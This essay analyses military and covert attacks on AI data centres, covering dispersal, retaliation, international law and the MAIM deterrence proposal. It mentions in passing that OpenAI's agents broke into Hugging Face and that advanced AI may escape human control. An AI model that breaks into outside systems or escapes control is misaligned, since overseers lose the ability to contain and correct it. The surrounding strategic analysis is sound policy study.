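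Cyberattacks and covert sabotage have similar limits. They might delay a project for longer than bombing would if the developer needed months to discover why its work was going wrong. But once the developer found the cause, it could restore an earlier copy of its work and shut the attacker out. Iran was installing new centrifuges within months of Stuxnet. A saboteur may also find it hard to measure the delay, because disappointing results can have many causes other than sabotage.

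### Going underground

The UAE is the clearest case of a government changing its AI plans because of attacks. It had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 10-square-mile site, with Stargate UAE as the first phase. According to a September Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, most of the project will now probably be split among data centres in several parts of the country. Officials are considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. They also plan air defences and are likely to add blast-resistant concrete and extra backup systems.

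The first gigawatt should go ahead at the original site with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. OpenAI expected to use about a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Iran may therefore have slowed the project without hitting it, although companies can delay signing a lease for many other reasons.

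Public evidence on the cost of building underground is poor. Reuters could not find out how much the new plan would add to the budget or the schedule. Tom's Hardware expects underground construction to cost more but gives no figure. Olshansky considers it unrealistic to build a data centre deep enough to survive a direct hit, though he runs a modest hosting company and the UAE has far more money. Operators in the United States, China and Europe already run data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves. A site for training frontier models would be a much bigger undertaking, because nearly all the power it used would become heat that the operator had to remove from the rock.

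For a company in a race, the delay from building underground might matter more than the expense. If it added 10 per cent to the cost of Stargate UAE's first phase, the builders could probably raise the extra $3 billion. But the record for computing capacity at a single site has been doubling every seven months. At that rate it more than triples in a year, so a site that would have matched the record would have less than a third of the largest site's capacity if digging delayed its opening by a year. Companies are therefore likely to keep building on the surface unless a government pays or forces them to build underground. A rival that saw a project moving underground might also decide to attack before the move was complete, as Israeli leaders considered doing when Iran built Fordow.

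Protection against drones is cheaper, but it is hard to tell how well it works. Uninterrupted service does not show that a data centre was well protected. Some Russian commentators argued that Sberbank had protected its data centre better than Yandex because its customers noticed no disruption, but the Balakovo site was unfinished and Sberbank has two others, so its services might have kept running even if the drones had wrecked the building.

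### Spreading the work over many sites

MiroHost's experience suggests that spare capacity protects a service better than strong walls do, as long as it is outside the area under attack. Amazon's zones in Bahrain were too close together to be safe in the same war, and Yandex lost all or part of three of its five sites within a week, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026). MiroHost's reserves were in three NATO countries, which Russia could not have bombed without starting a much larger war. Companies with data centres in allied countries would have similar protection.

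Training an AI model is harder to spread across distant sites than running a website. Each group of chips uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model should change, then the groups combine their results and continue. In ordinary training this happens about once a second, so the chips need extremely fast connections. Links between distant cities are slower and carry less data. Researchers have reduced the problem by letting each site work alone for longer before it shares its results. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested one such method, DiLoCo, on small models, and it matched ordinary training with about 500 times less communication.

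Leading companies now use more than one site for some of their largest training runs. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater site in Wisconsin with another in Atlanta to work on the same run. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over about two dozen sites. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, is even easier to divide, because the model can practise at sites that rarely need to communicate.

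Training over the ordinary internet, on computers with many different owners, is much less advanced. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier runs. A state that had lost all its big data centres could not simply switch to thousands of small ones. Companies have linked their large sites mainly because no single place could supply enough power, not to survive an attack. If a company needs every linked site to finish its model on time, linking them does little to protect its schedule.

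A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much dispersal could reduce the value of an attack. Suppose the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each site, independently of the others, and the project stops only if every site is destroyed. As in the earlier example, domination and a major war would be equally bad for the attacker, and the strike would add 15 percentage points to the chance of a major war.

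| Number of sites | Chance of destroying all of them (s) | Chance of dominance above which attacking is worthwhile (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 19% |
| 3 | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 33% | 46% |
| 10 | 11% | Never worthwhile |

Attacking more sites would probably also increase the risk of a major war, which would make the strike look even worse. Dispersal protects a project's schedule much less than its survival, because an attacker who wanted only to slow the project would have a much easier task. If the project needed at least four of its five sites to stay on schedule, the attacker would have to destroy only two, and would succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

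Companies and governments also learn from being attacked. Yandex now switches on backups automatically for new cloud machines, and some Russian companies have begun moving their computing abroad, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. In November President Putin ordered commercial data centre operators to hold 10 per cent of their capacity in reserve. A second round of strikes on the same scale would probably cause less disruption than the first.

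### Whether a few months would be enough

Judging by the evidence from 2026, a successful attack on ordinary data centres disrupts their owner's operations for between a few weeks and a little over six months. Yandex needed about three weeks to restore its main services, and Mediasat cites an estimate that rebuilding its data centres could take up to six months if nobody attacked them again. Amazon had not fully recovered after more than six months, in a region where the fighting might resume. Replacing a frontier data centre could take longer because of its size, but its owner would have more money and more sites to use in the meantime.

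Estimates of the gap between the United States and China are of similar length. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures compare released models, so they may miss a larger lead inside a laboratory. Estimates for Russia vary more widely. Sberbank puts its own lag at up to nine months, while the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university that puts Russia's at three to five years.

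Suppose an American project is 12 months from a system that could give the United States dominance, and a Chinese project is seven months behind it. If China attacked and delayed the American project by six months, the Americans would still finish one month ahead. A nine-month delay would put China two months ahead, but if the United States then retaliated and delayed the Chinese project by six months, the Americans would finish four months ahead.

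A leading state could more easily conclude that attacking a weaker rival was worthwhile, because any delay would add to its lead. Even so, it would gain only time, and it would have to decide how to use that time.

Delay would matter more once AI was speeding up its own development. If research ran ten times faster than before, a developer interrupted for six months would lose as much progress as it used to make in five years. Leaders might therefore think that even a brief delay justified a great risk. A weaker state could also use a few months to protect its nuclear forces or negotiate from a better position. But it would have to attack without knowing how long the delay would last or how far behind it was. An error of a few months in either estimate could determine whether the attack made any difference.

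To hold a rival back for years, the attacker would have to keep finding and destroying new sites as fast as the rival could build them. That would be a long bombing campaign, and against a nuclear power it could hardly stay limited to data centres.

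## Judging retaliation, escalation and legality

A nuclear-armed state that lost a data centre to enemy bombs would almost certainly retaliate, but probably not with nuclear weapons at first. The closest precedent is the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India fired missiles at places in Pakistan that it linked to a terrorist attack in Kashmir. Pakistan retaliated, each side attacked the other's air bases, and they agreed a ceasefire on the fourth day. Russia has likewise used only conventional weapons in reply to Ukrainian attacks on its territory, even after Ukraine destroyed some of its nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025.

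Fighting on a nuclear power's soil can therefore stay limited. But neither India nor Ukraine was trying to stop its enemy from gaining a permanent advantage. An attacker with that aim would have to keep bombing, so a ceasefire would be harder to reach.

### How the victim might respond

A cyberattack would be the quickest reply. In 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had got into the networks of American energy, water and transport companies, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. The damage from such an attack is hard to estimate. States have nearly always used cyber weapons for limited, tactical purposes, partly because attackers could not predict the effects and lacked enough experts (Sulmeyer, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*), but AI agents may change that.

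Economic retaliation would hurt both sides and take longer to work. China could withhold rare earths, as it partly did in 2025. Many electronics and weapons need these metals. The United States could freeze Chinese assets and stop selling chips to China. After a bombing, leaders would probably combine such measures with more forceful ones.

Public anger would push them towards a military response, most obviously against the attacker's own data centres or the base that launched the attack. The United States could hit mainland China from nearby bases and ships. China has few conventional weapons that can reach Indiana, so it might hit an American base in Japan instead, which could bring Japan into the war. If China fired a conventionally armed long-range missile at the American mainland, American commanders could not rule out a nuclear warhead until it landed.

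Leaders would seriously consider using nuclear weapons mainly if they feared losing them. Some of the radars and command systems that defend a country against ordinary air raids may also serve its nuclear forces, a problem that the nuclear policy scholar James Acton calls entanglement. If a government's radars failed just as its AI project was bombed, it might conclude that an attack meant to destroy its nuclear forces had begun.

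Leaders deciding how to retaliate would also consider how many people the attack had killed and how many their response might kill. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an unmanned American drone, President Trump called off an air strike on Iran when he heard that it might kill 150 people. American forces reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. Few people work in a data centre, so an attack on one might kill nobody, which would give the victim's leaders some room to choose a milder response.

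The earlier examples assumed that bombing adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a major war and that covert sabotage adds 3. One way to arrive at these figures is to multiply the chances of each step towards war. Suppose the victim of a bombing has a 75 per cent chance of retaliating with force, the attacker then has a 50 per cent chance of striking again, and that second exchange has a 40 per cent chance of growing into a major war. The chance of a major war is then 15 per cent. If the victim of sabotage has only a 15 per cent chance of retaliating with force, and the other two figures stay the same, the result is 3 per cent.

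Three rounds of bombing, each with a 15 per cent risk of major war, would carry a total risk of about 39 per cent. If the whole campaign still had only an even chance of working, and a rival's dominance would be as bad as a major war, attacking would make sense only if leaders put the chance of that dominance above 77 per cent. For a single raid, the threshold would be 30 per cent.

### What the two governments have said they would do

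The United States deliberately leaves its nuclear threshold vague. Its 2018 nuclear posture review, a formal policy statement, allowed for nuclear use in extreme circumstances, including "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on American or allied infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney take this to cover a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and the wording does not exclude any means of attack. The Biden administration's 2022 review was more restrained, but it still gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very grave consequences. Destroying one data centre would probably fall well short of that, though crippling the whole American AI industry might not.

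Since 2011, the United States has claimed the right to respond to cyberattacks with any necessary means, including military force. An attacker therefore cannot be sure that hacking a data centre would bring only hacking in return.

China promised at its first nuclear test in 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and repeated the promise in a 2025 white paper on arms control. If the promise holds, a conventional strike on a Chinese data centre would not bring a nuclear response. But the Pentagon has judged in recent reports on China's armed forces that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional attack threatened its nuclear forces or had effects comparable to a nuclear strike. China's general military doctrine is that it will not attack unless attacked but will then certainly counterattack, and Beijing has not said what would count as an attack in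 cyberspace.

Neither government has publicly stated how it would respond to an attack on an AI project, so an attacker would have to guess from policies written for other purposes.

### Whether fear of retaliation would prevent a strike

Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of retaliation might deter the strike. They suggest that China's leaders could prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They add that people regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable, so a government would need great confidence in its fears to strike first. They also describe, without endorsing, a policy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation.

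A threat of massive retaliation for a strike on a data centre would be hard to make believable. When the Eisenhower administration threatened massive retaliation against Communist aggression in the 1950s, critics asked whether it would really invite the destruction of American cities over a minor attack. China could similarly doubt that the United States would take that risk over a data centre. A threat to respond in proportion is more believable, but a desperate government might decide it could bear the retaliation.

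The loser might become this desperate if it feared losing its nuclear deterrent. An essay in Lawfare considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If he is right, the first nuclear power to build AGI would soon be the only nuclear power left, and could demand tribute from other countries or annex them. The essay treats his claim as uncertain, but a government that believed it would expect to lose its power to retaliate, and with it any hope of resisting later demands.

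Governments have risked war over smaller stakes than transformative AI. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 although its planners doubted that it could win a long war. An American embargo had cut off most of its oil, its reserves were shrinking, and its leaders chose to fight at poor odds rather than give up their conquests in China.

In 1941, however, the United States had no nuclear weapons, and Japan's leaders could see their oil running out, whereas subjection by an AI is a forecast. Leaders who thought subjection twice as bad as a major war would still need to put its probability above 39 per cent to justify the three-round campaign. They could instead spend the money on making their nuclear forces harder to find, as Fearon recommends. Fear of retaliation should therefore prevent most open attacks between the United States and China, but it restrains covert sabotage much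 less, because a saboteur can hope to escape blame.

### Stokes's call to prepare for intervention

Jacob Stokes, who advised then-Vice-President Joe Biden on national security, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS in August 2026. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether it will arrive, and considers what Washington and Beijing would do in four phases: when both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to achieve it, when only one has it, and when both do.

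Stokes discusses forcible intervention if a surprise breakthrough brings China to AGI, or close to it, before the United States. Washington could then try to sabotage the Chinese system by infiltrating the site or by hacking. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the Bulgarian news portal Dir (2026), his reason is that states already tolerate some hacking as normal practice below the level of war.

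Bombing is his last option. He says conventional weapons could destroy a data centre, but calls this the most dangerous choice and the most likely to escalate. He warns that it would cross a threshold that neither country has yet crossed with the other.

Stokes's recommendation is more cautious than bombing Chinese data centres, which TechRadar reported he had suggested. He wants the government to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene, and to develop a technically sophisticated way of tracking what goes into AGI and when AI systems pass important thresholds. He also wants it to prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, although he concedes that American intelligence has not for decades been organised to gather technological secrets. He supports diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. At an online event about the report, he added that defence and intelligence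 agencies should start working out what they would need to know to justify intervening.

An exercise of this kind could show officials that an attack would fail or start a war, making them less likely to order one. It could also leave behind plans and intelligence that make bombing easier to choose in a crisis. Much would depend on whether the players on the Chinese side were free to respond as they thought Beijing would. Dir's main complaint about the report is that Stokes does not consider China's likely response to the bombing, which is the part of the calculation that matters most.

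William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres over how China might use them in future. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself. Stokes's reasoning seems to apply to China too, and China now has more cause to use it because the United States is ahead.

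The reaction in Chinese media was hostile. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and described the proposal as a preemptive strike, though the proposal is for a preventive one. It emphasised that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, had helped to found CNAS, and warned that such ideas could become American policy. A commentary on the Chinese-language site Huaqiao (2026) accepted that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argued that discussing such strikes openly worsens the atmosphere. Neither article indicates how Beijing would retaliate, but they suggest that Chinese officials could mistake a planning exercise for preparations to attack, and respond by hiding or dispersing their projects.

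### Four routes to a great-power war

The state that is behind in AI might attack the leader, which today would mean China attacking the United States. Such an attack would be hard to carry out with conventional weapons and would have to reach many sites. China would be more likely to begin with sabotage. The danger of a major war would come from the American response, especially if the United States bombed mainland China and Chinese commanders could not tell whether their nuclear forces were also a target.

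Alternatively, the leader might attack to keep its lead, which Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely. However, the United States has less violent ways of slowing China down. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in data centres in third countries. Washington could try to cut off that access. In the simplest version of the game that Root analyses, both countries choose sabotage even though both would grow fastest by cooperating. The worst case is a leader that believes its AI could soon protect it from retaliation. Its rival might then put nuclear forces on higher alert to avoid losing them, which would increase the risk of a launch by mistake.

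A war over Taiwan could also become part of the contest over AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, although it has begun to produce some in Arizona. A blockade or invasion could stop production in Taiwan and slow American AI without any attack on American soil. Perry World House expects Chinese companies to keep relying on American-designed chips in the short term, so China would suffer too. But it would have less to lose, because export controls already limit how many it can buy. If Beijing thought it was losing the AI race, the factories would give it another reason to act against Taiwan and Washington another reason to defend the island.

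The factories could also make such a war harder to contain. In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip plants if China invaded, to make the island less worth conquering. Data centres would be at risk because both sides' armed forces use AI. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that new clusters of data centres will change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. China might attack a data centre to disrupt American operations around Taiwan, and Washington might mistake this for an attempt to cripple its AGI projects.

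CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a war game in which China moved against Taiwan while using cyberattacks to delay American reinforcements. Each side divided tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five were in the AI layer that increasingly runs them. The American team spread its defences across both kinds, and the attackers then concentrated on West Coast ports. This suggests that a country fighting over Taiwan may have more urgent targets than its enemy's AI laboratories, although the game did not test attacks on AGI projects.

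Finally, a government might misread a covert operation or blame the wrong country for it. Software planted in a laboratory's network to spy on a project could often be used to damage it too, so a victim that finds the software cannot easily tell whether its rival intended espionage or sabotage. Accidents could also look like sabotage. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre shut down more than 600 public systems. If a similar fire halted a major training run during a crisis over AI, officials would be under pressure to name a culprit before investigators had finished. Players in RAND's *Infinite Potential* games struggled to identify a culprit in time.

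The record of past cyberattacks is fairly reassuring, but it may be a poor guide to sabotage of an AI project, which would probably happen in a severe crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) reports the optimists' argument that no state has responded to a cyberattack with an armed attack, despite serious damage to hospitals and power grids. Healey and Jervis themselves think that cyber operations can relieve tension in calm times but make a severe crisis more dangerous.

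The last two routes seem more likely than a deliberate surprise attack. Neither requires leaders to decide that AGI is worth a war, since a quarrel over Taiwan or a mistake about who damaged what could start one.

### Whether attacking first would be lawful

A state that bombed a rival's data centre in peacetime would very probably break international law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China each have a veto and would block an attack on themselves. Without that authorisation, the attacker would have to rely on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

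Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force just before an attack arrives. Those who believe this is lawful usually rely on the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its use of force had to be reasonable. Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

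A strike to stop a training run would fail this test. The target state would not be attacking or about to attack, and the striking state would have months to negotiate or try other means. The Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Osirak as a violation of the Charter. A UN panel concluded in 2004 that a state facing a danger that is not yet imminent should take its case to the Council.

An attacker's best legal argument would be that it was about to lose its last chance to defend itself. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments judging whether an attack is imminent should consider how probable and grave it is, and whether they will have another opportunity to prevent it. He was writing about attacks by armed groups such as terrorists. A government could apply his reasoning to a rival's AI that would soon be impossible to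 resist, but it would still need evidence that the rival planned to attack, because having the means is not enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that states will find it easy to justify disrupting a rival's bid for superintelligence as self-preservation. That argument may persuade voters at home, but the UN Charter contains no general right of self-preservation. States could consent in advance to enforcement by joining a treaty, but a state that refused to join would keep the Charter's protection. Article 2(4) prohibits threats of force as well as its use, so a state's public warning that it will bomb a data centre may itself be unlawful.

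The law on sabotage is less settled. Many governments accept that a cyberattack is a use of force if it causes damage comparable to a bomb's, so physically wrecking thousands of chips might count. Quietly spoiling a training run might violate the victim's sovereignty without being a use of force.

These rules would affect what happened after a strike, though they would not stop a government that believed its survival was at stake. A country that was bombed would have a clear right to defend itself, and its allies could lawfully help. An attack on Indiana would hit territory that NATO's members have promised to defend. An American attack on China would put the Japanese government in a difficult position if the United States wanted to use its bases in Japan.

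### When a data centre is a lawful target in war

Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict determines what each side may attack, regardless of who started the war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this law to the strikes of March 2026. A building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

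A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs military AI would usually qualify as a military objective. A contract between its owner and an army would not be enough, because the building itself has to serve the armed forces or be practically certain to do so. A data centre that had trained a military model in the past would no longer qualify on that ground alone. To justify striking a commercial AGI project, the attacker would need to show more than a suspicion that the army might one day use the finished model.

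Attackers must also establish before a strike that a building is a military target, and treat it as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had struck the Amazon sites to identify their role in supporting enemy forces, which Just Security rejects as a lawful reason. The Intercept (2026) reports that an Iranian news agency then listed dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others as enemy infrastructure. Listing these sites would not make them lawful targets unless Iran had evidence about each one. American rules generally require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on its bases, so data centres on American soil are more likely to be lawful targets than those in the Gulf.

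Many data centres serve both civilians and armed forces. The prevailing view is that military use makes the whole building a lawful target, but the attack must still not cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military gain. Suppose an army uses one of a building's ten halls, and hospitals and banks use the other nine. The United States and Israel would not count the destruction of the nine halls as civilian harm if the attacker could not hit the army's hall separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it, and would expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers.

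On either view, the attacker has to consider foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, for example if a hospital lost its systems. Disruption to online banking does not count unless it leads to physical harm. If the army can carry on from a backup site, an attack gains little, so less civilian harm is enough to make it unlawful.

Armed forces are also supposed to keep military computing separate from civilian systems where they can, to reduce the danger to civilians. South Korea built a dedicated defence data centre, and Amazon supplies the Pentagon with self-contained units. Israel argues that commercial cloud companies offer it computing power that state-owned data centres could not. An army that wanted to use the most advanced AI would face the same difficulty, because the chips that run it are mostly in commercial data centres.

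## Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Fear of retaliation restrains covert sabotage much less than it restrains bombing, so any government racing towards superintelligence has to expect rivals to interfere. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025, uses that expectation as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if each great power can cripple the others' AI projects, and all of them know it, none will gain by trying to dominate the rest.

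### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether or not its makers can control it. They expect threatened states to prefer sabotage to waiting, and think it is feasible because frontier AI depends on huge, visible data centres and a fragile supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security, and that improving it would take time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend on research. Attacking is therefore much easier than defending. Leaders who understood this would expect to lose a project before it was finished, and would have little reason to begin one.

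In this account, MAIM is already the default, because states have spies and military hackers and don't need an agreement to bring it about. Hendrycks and Khoja use this point to answer the criticism that governments might lack the foresight to act. They point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and that cyber commands prepare attacks on foreign technology even in calm times. This is a good reason to expect states to prepare, but a developer will hold back only if it expects its rival to carry out the attacks it has prepared.

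Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder:

1. espionage, to find out what the rival is building;
2. covert sabotage, which the rival may not notice or be able to trace;
3. open cyberattacks that disrupt the project;
4. kinetic attacks on data centres;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary because milder measures should be enough. The escalation ladder is a Cold War idea. The strategist Herman Kahn published one with 44 rungs in 1965, most of them involving nuclear weapons.

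According to MIRI, an escalation ladder gives the developer a chance to back down at each rung and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures work before trying harsher ones. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks have failed, a state can also use a limited attack to tell a rival it has crossed a line.

A covert attack is a poor way to send that message. A company whose training run goes badly may blame its own engineers, and then its government never learns that it was warned. If the company does find evidence of sabotage, the government may suspect the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to a similar objection that MAIM does not depend on knowing who was responsible, since the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whoever carries it out. That is true of the general risk, but a government that wants its rival to understand a particular demand would have to admit what it had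 done, at least in private, and give up much of the safety of acting covertly.

### Keeping the arrangement stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect MAIM to stay peaceful unless states maintain it. They want states to agree on the escalation ladder, so that a government whose project suffers a cyberattack does not mistake it for the start of a war. They recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and discouraging states from fortifying AI projects. They also want states to let rivals see enough of their AI work to tell ordinary uses from a bid for dominance, possibly with AI systems helping to inspect it.

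Putting data centres in remote places would reduce the number of people an attack might kill, and so reduce the pressure on the victim to retaliate. It would also make an attack easier to order, because leaders who would never bomb a building in a city might consider bombing one in a desert.

The advice against fortification is harder to follow, because governments and companies have many reasons to protect a data centre besides seeking dominance. The UAE is considering putting its data centres inside mountains because Iran attacked it with drones. Companies also need security to keep out thieves and, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, to contain their own AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want companies to guard their models against terrorists, so security under MAIM would have to be good enough to stop terrorists but not a great power. In IAPS's review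 of the debate, Oscar Delaney accepts that a government in favour of MAIM should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, but few governments would willingly leave their most valuable technology open to foreign spies.

A comment defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that a state could threaten to attack any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. This would protect the state's ability to intervene later. But the state would have to decide whether to attack while its rival was still digging, years before anyone could know what the site would be used for.

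Transparency would make all of this easier, but MIRI's objection that a state needs inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to obtain them still applies. MIRI considers whether a state could instead demand inspections by threatening other targets, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. It says this is apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the prospect of sabotage would give them one. They may be right that pressure helps, but a government that gave in to it would have a motive to show the inspectors as little as possible.

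### Preventing an act or punishing it

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAD, a state deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, which political scientists call deterrence by punishment. MAIM relies instead on deterrence by denial, in which a state threatens to make its rival's project fail before it is finished.

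A threat of denial is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of retaliation, because sabotaging a dangerous project would protect the saboteur. Destroying an enemy's cities would not bring back one's own, so the enemy may doubt that anyone would do it. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, provided that it works.

But denial has to work nearly every time if the prize is large. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, that trying to build it uses resources worth 5, and that a state whose project fails loses only those resources. If sabotage stops the project with probability s, trying is worthwhile whenever (1 − s) × 100 is more than 5, so sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter the attempt. In the earlier examples, covert sabotage succeeded 30 per cent of the time and bombing 50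 per cent.

The required success rate falls to 55 per cent if racing also brings sanctions or other harm worth 40. MIRI likewise concludes, without using numbers, that MAIM would have to rely on threats against other things the racing state values, because sabotage alone probably only delays a project. Those threats are the most likely to lead to war.

MIRI's evidence that sabotage only delays AI development is suggestive. Its essay cites the limited damage from Stuxnet, developers' ability to return to an earlier copy of a model, and two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. In these exercises, the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects slowed down, but in the games its author had seen, espionage, cyberattacks and even strikes did not halt AI development. This is a small sample, and the games' designers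 decide in advance roughly how well sabotage works.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal. A state loses its AI project whether it stops to avoid sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. The objection is slightly too strong, since stopping early saves money and avoids the risk of a fight, but these benefits are small compared with what superintelligence might be worth.

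Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If rivals specifically threatened the riskiest methods, such as fully automated AI research, it might choose safer ones. If it refused all talks and inspections and kept fortifying, other governments would learn that its intentions were hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would press on regardless of the consequences once it expected such a response.

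This is a reasonable case for slowing a race down, but a much weaker one for the original claim that nobody would gain by racing. The spending on protection also has a drawback, because it makes the next attempt at sabotage less likely to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt but not very encouraging, because sabotage of the programme was followed by bombing and then by a second war, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

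### Wildeford and Delaney's seven conditions

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They find that four do not hold for AI and that the other three are doubtful.

| Nuclear deterrence | AI | Does the condition hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | AI advances gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond | No |
| A state can see an attack coming | Developers may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge how dangerous they are | No |
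| The victim knows who attacked | An AI could imitate another country's methods | No |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable | Unclear |
| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and the developer can rebuild or move | Unclear |
| Owners are unlikely to lose control of their weapons | Advanced AI may escape human control | Unclear |
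| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet | No |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation, which MAIM does not depend on. They are right about two of the rows, because a state can disrupt a project without having been attacked first, so it does not need to identify an attacker or have weapons that would survive a first strike. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI, and that a state whose project was sabotaged could usually still sabotage its rival's.

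The possibility of losing control of an AI is mainly a reason to want deterrence rather than a defect in it, but it does set a deadline. A threat of sabotage has to succeed before a dangerous AI exists, whereas the threat of nuclear retaliation can deter for decades while the weapons sit unused.

The reply does not resolve the difficulties in the other rows. Red lines and visibility remain problems even if ambiguity can sometimes deter, and the chance that sabotage will fail matters more for MAIM than for MAD, because MAIM's purpose is to prevent the project. Hendrycks and Khoja also observe that MAD has succeeded even though reality has often strained its assumptions. Some of that success was luck. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided correctly that it was a false alarm.

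The condition that both sides understand the situation may be the hardest to meet in time. Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM would require governments to treat a large enough training run as close to an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja think norms will adapt, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted MAD only after nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities and several crises might have ended in war, and they may not have as long to get used to MAIM.

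Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue, in *Against racing to AGI*, that a government will hold back only if it thinks its rivals regard advanced AI as either extremely dangerous or decisive, and would act on that view. They recall President Kennedy's remark that there is always someone who doesn't get the word, which he made during the Cuban missile crisis when he heard that an American spy plane had strayed into Soviet airspace.

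### Will states behave this way?

Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting that states would sabotage one another's AI projects or recommending that they do so. Delaney's later review for IAPS treats these as separate claims. Someone could expect a great deal of sabotage and think it a disaster, or want states to restrain each other this way but doubt that they will.

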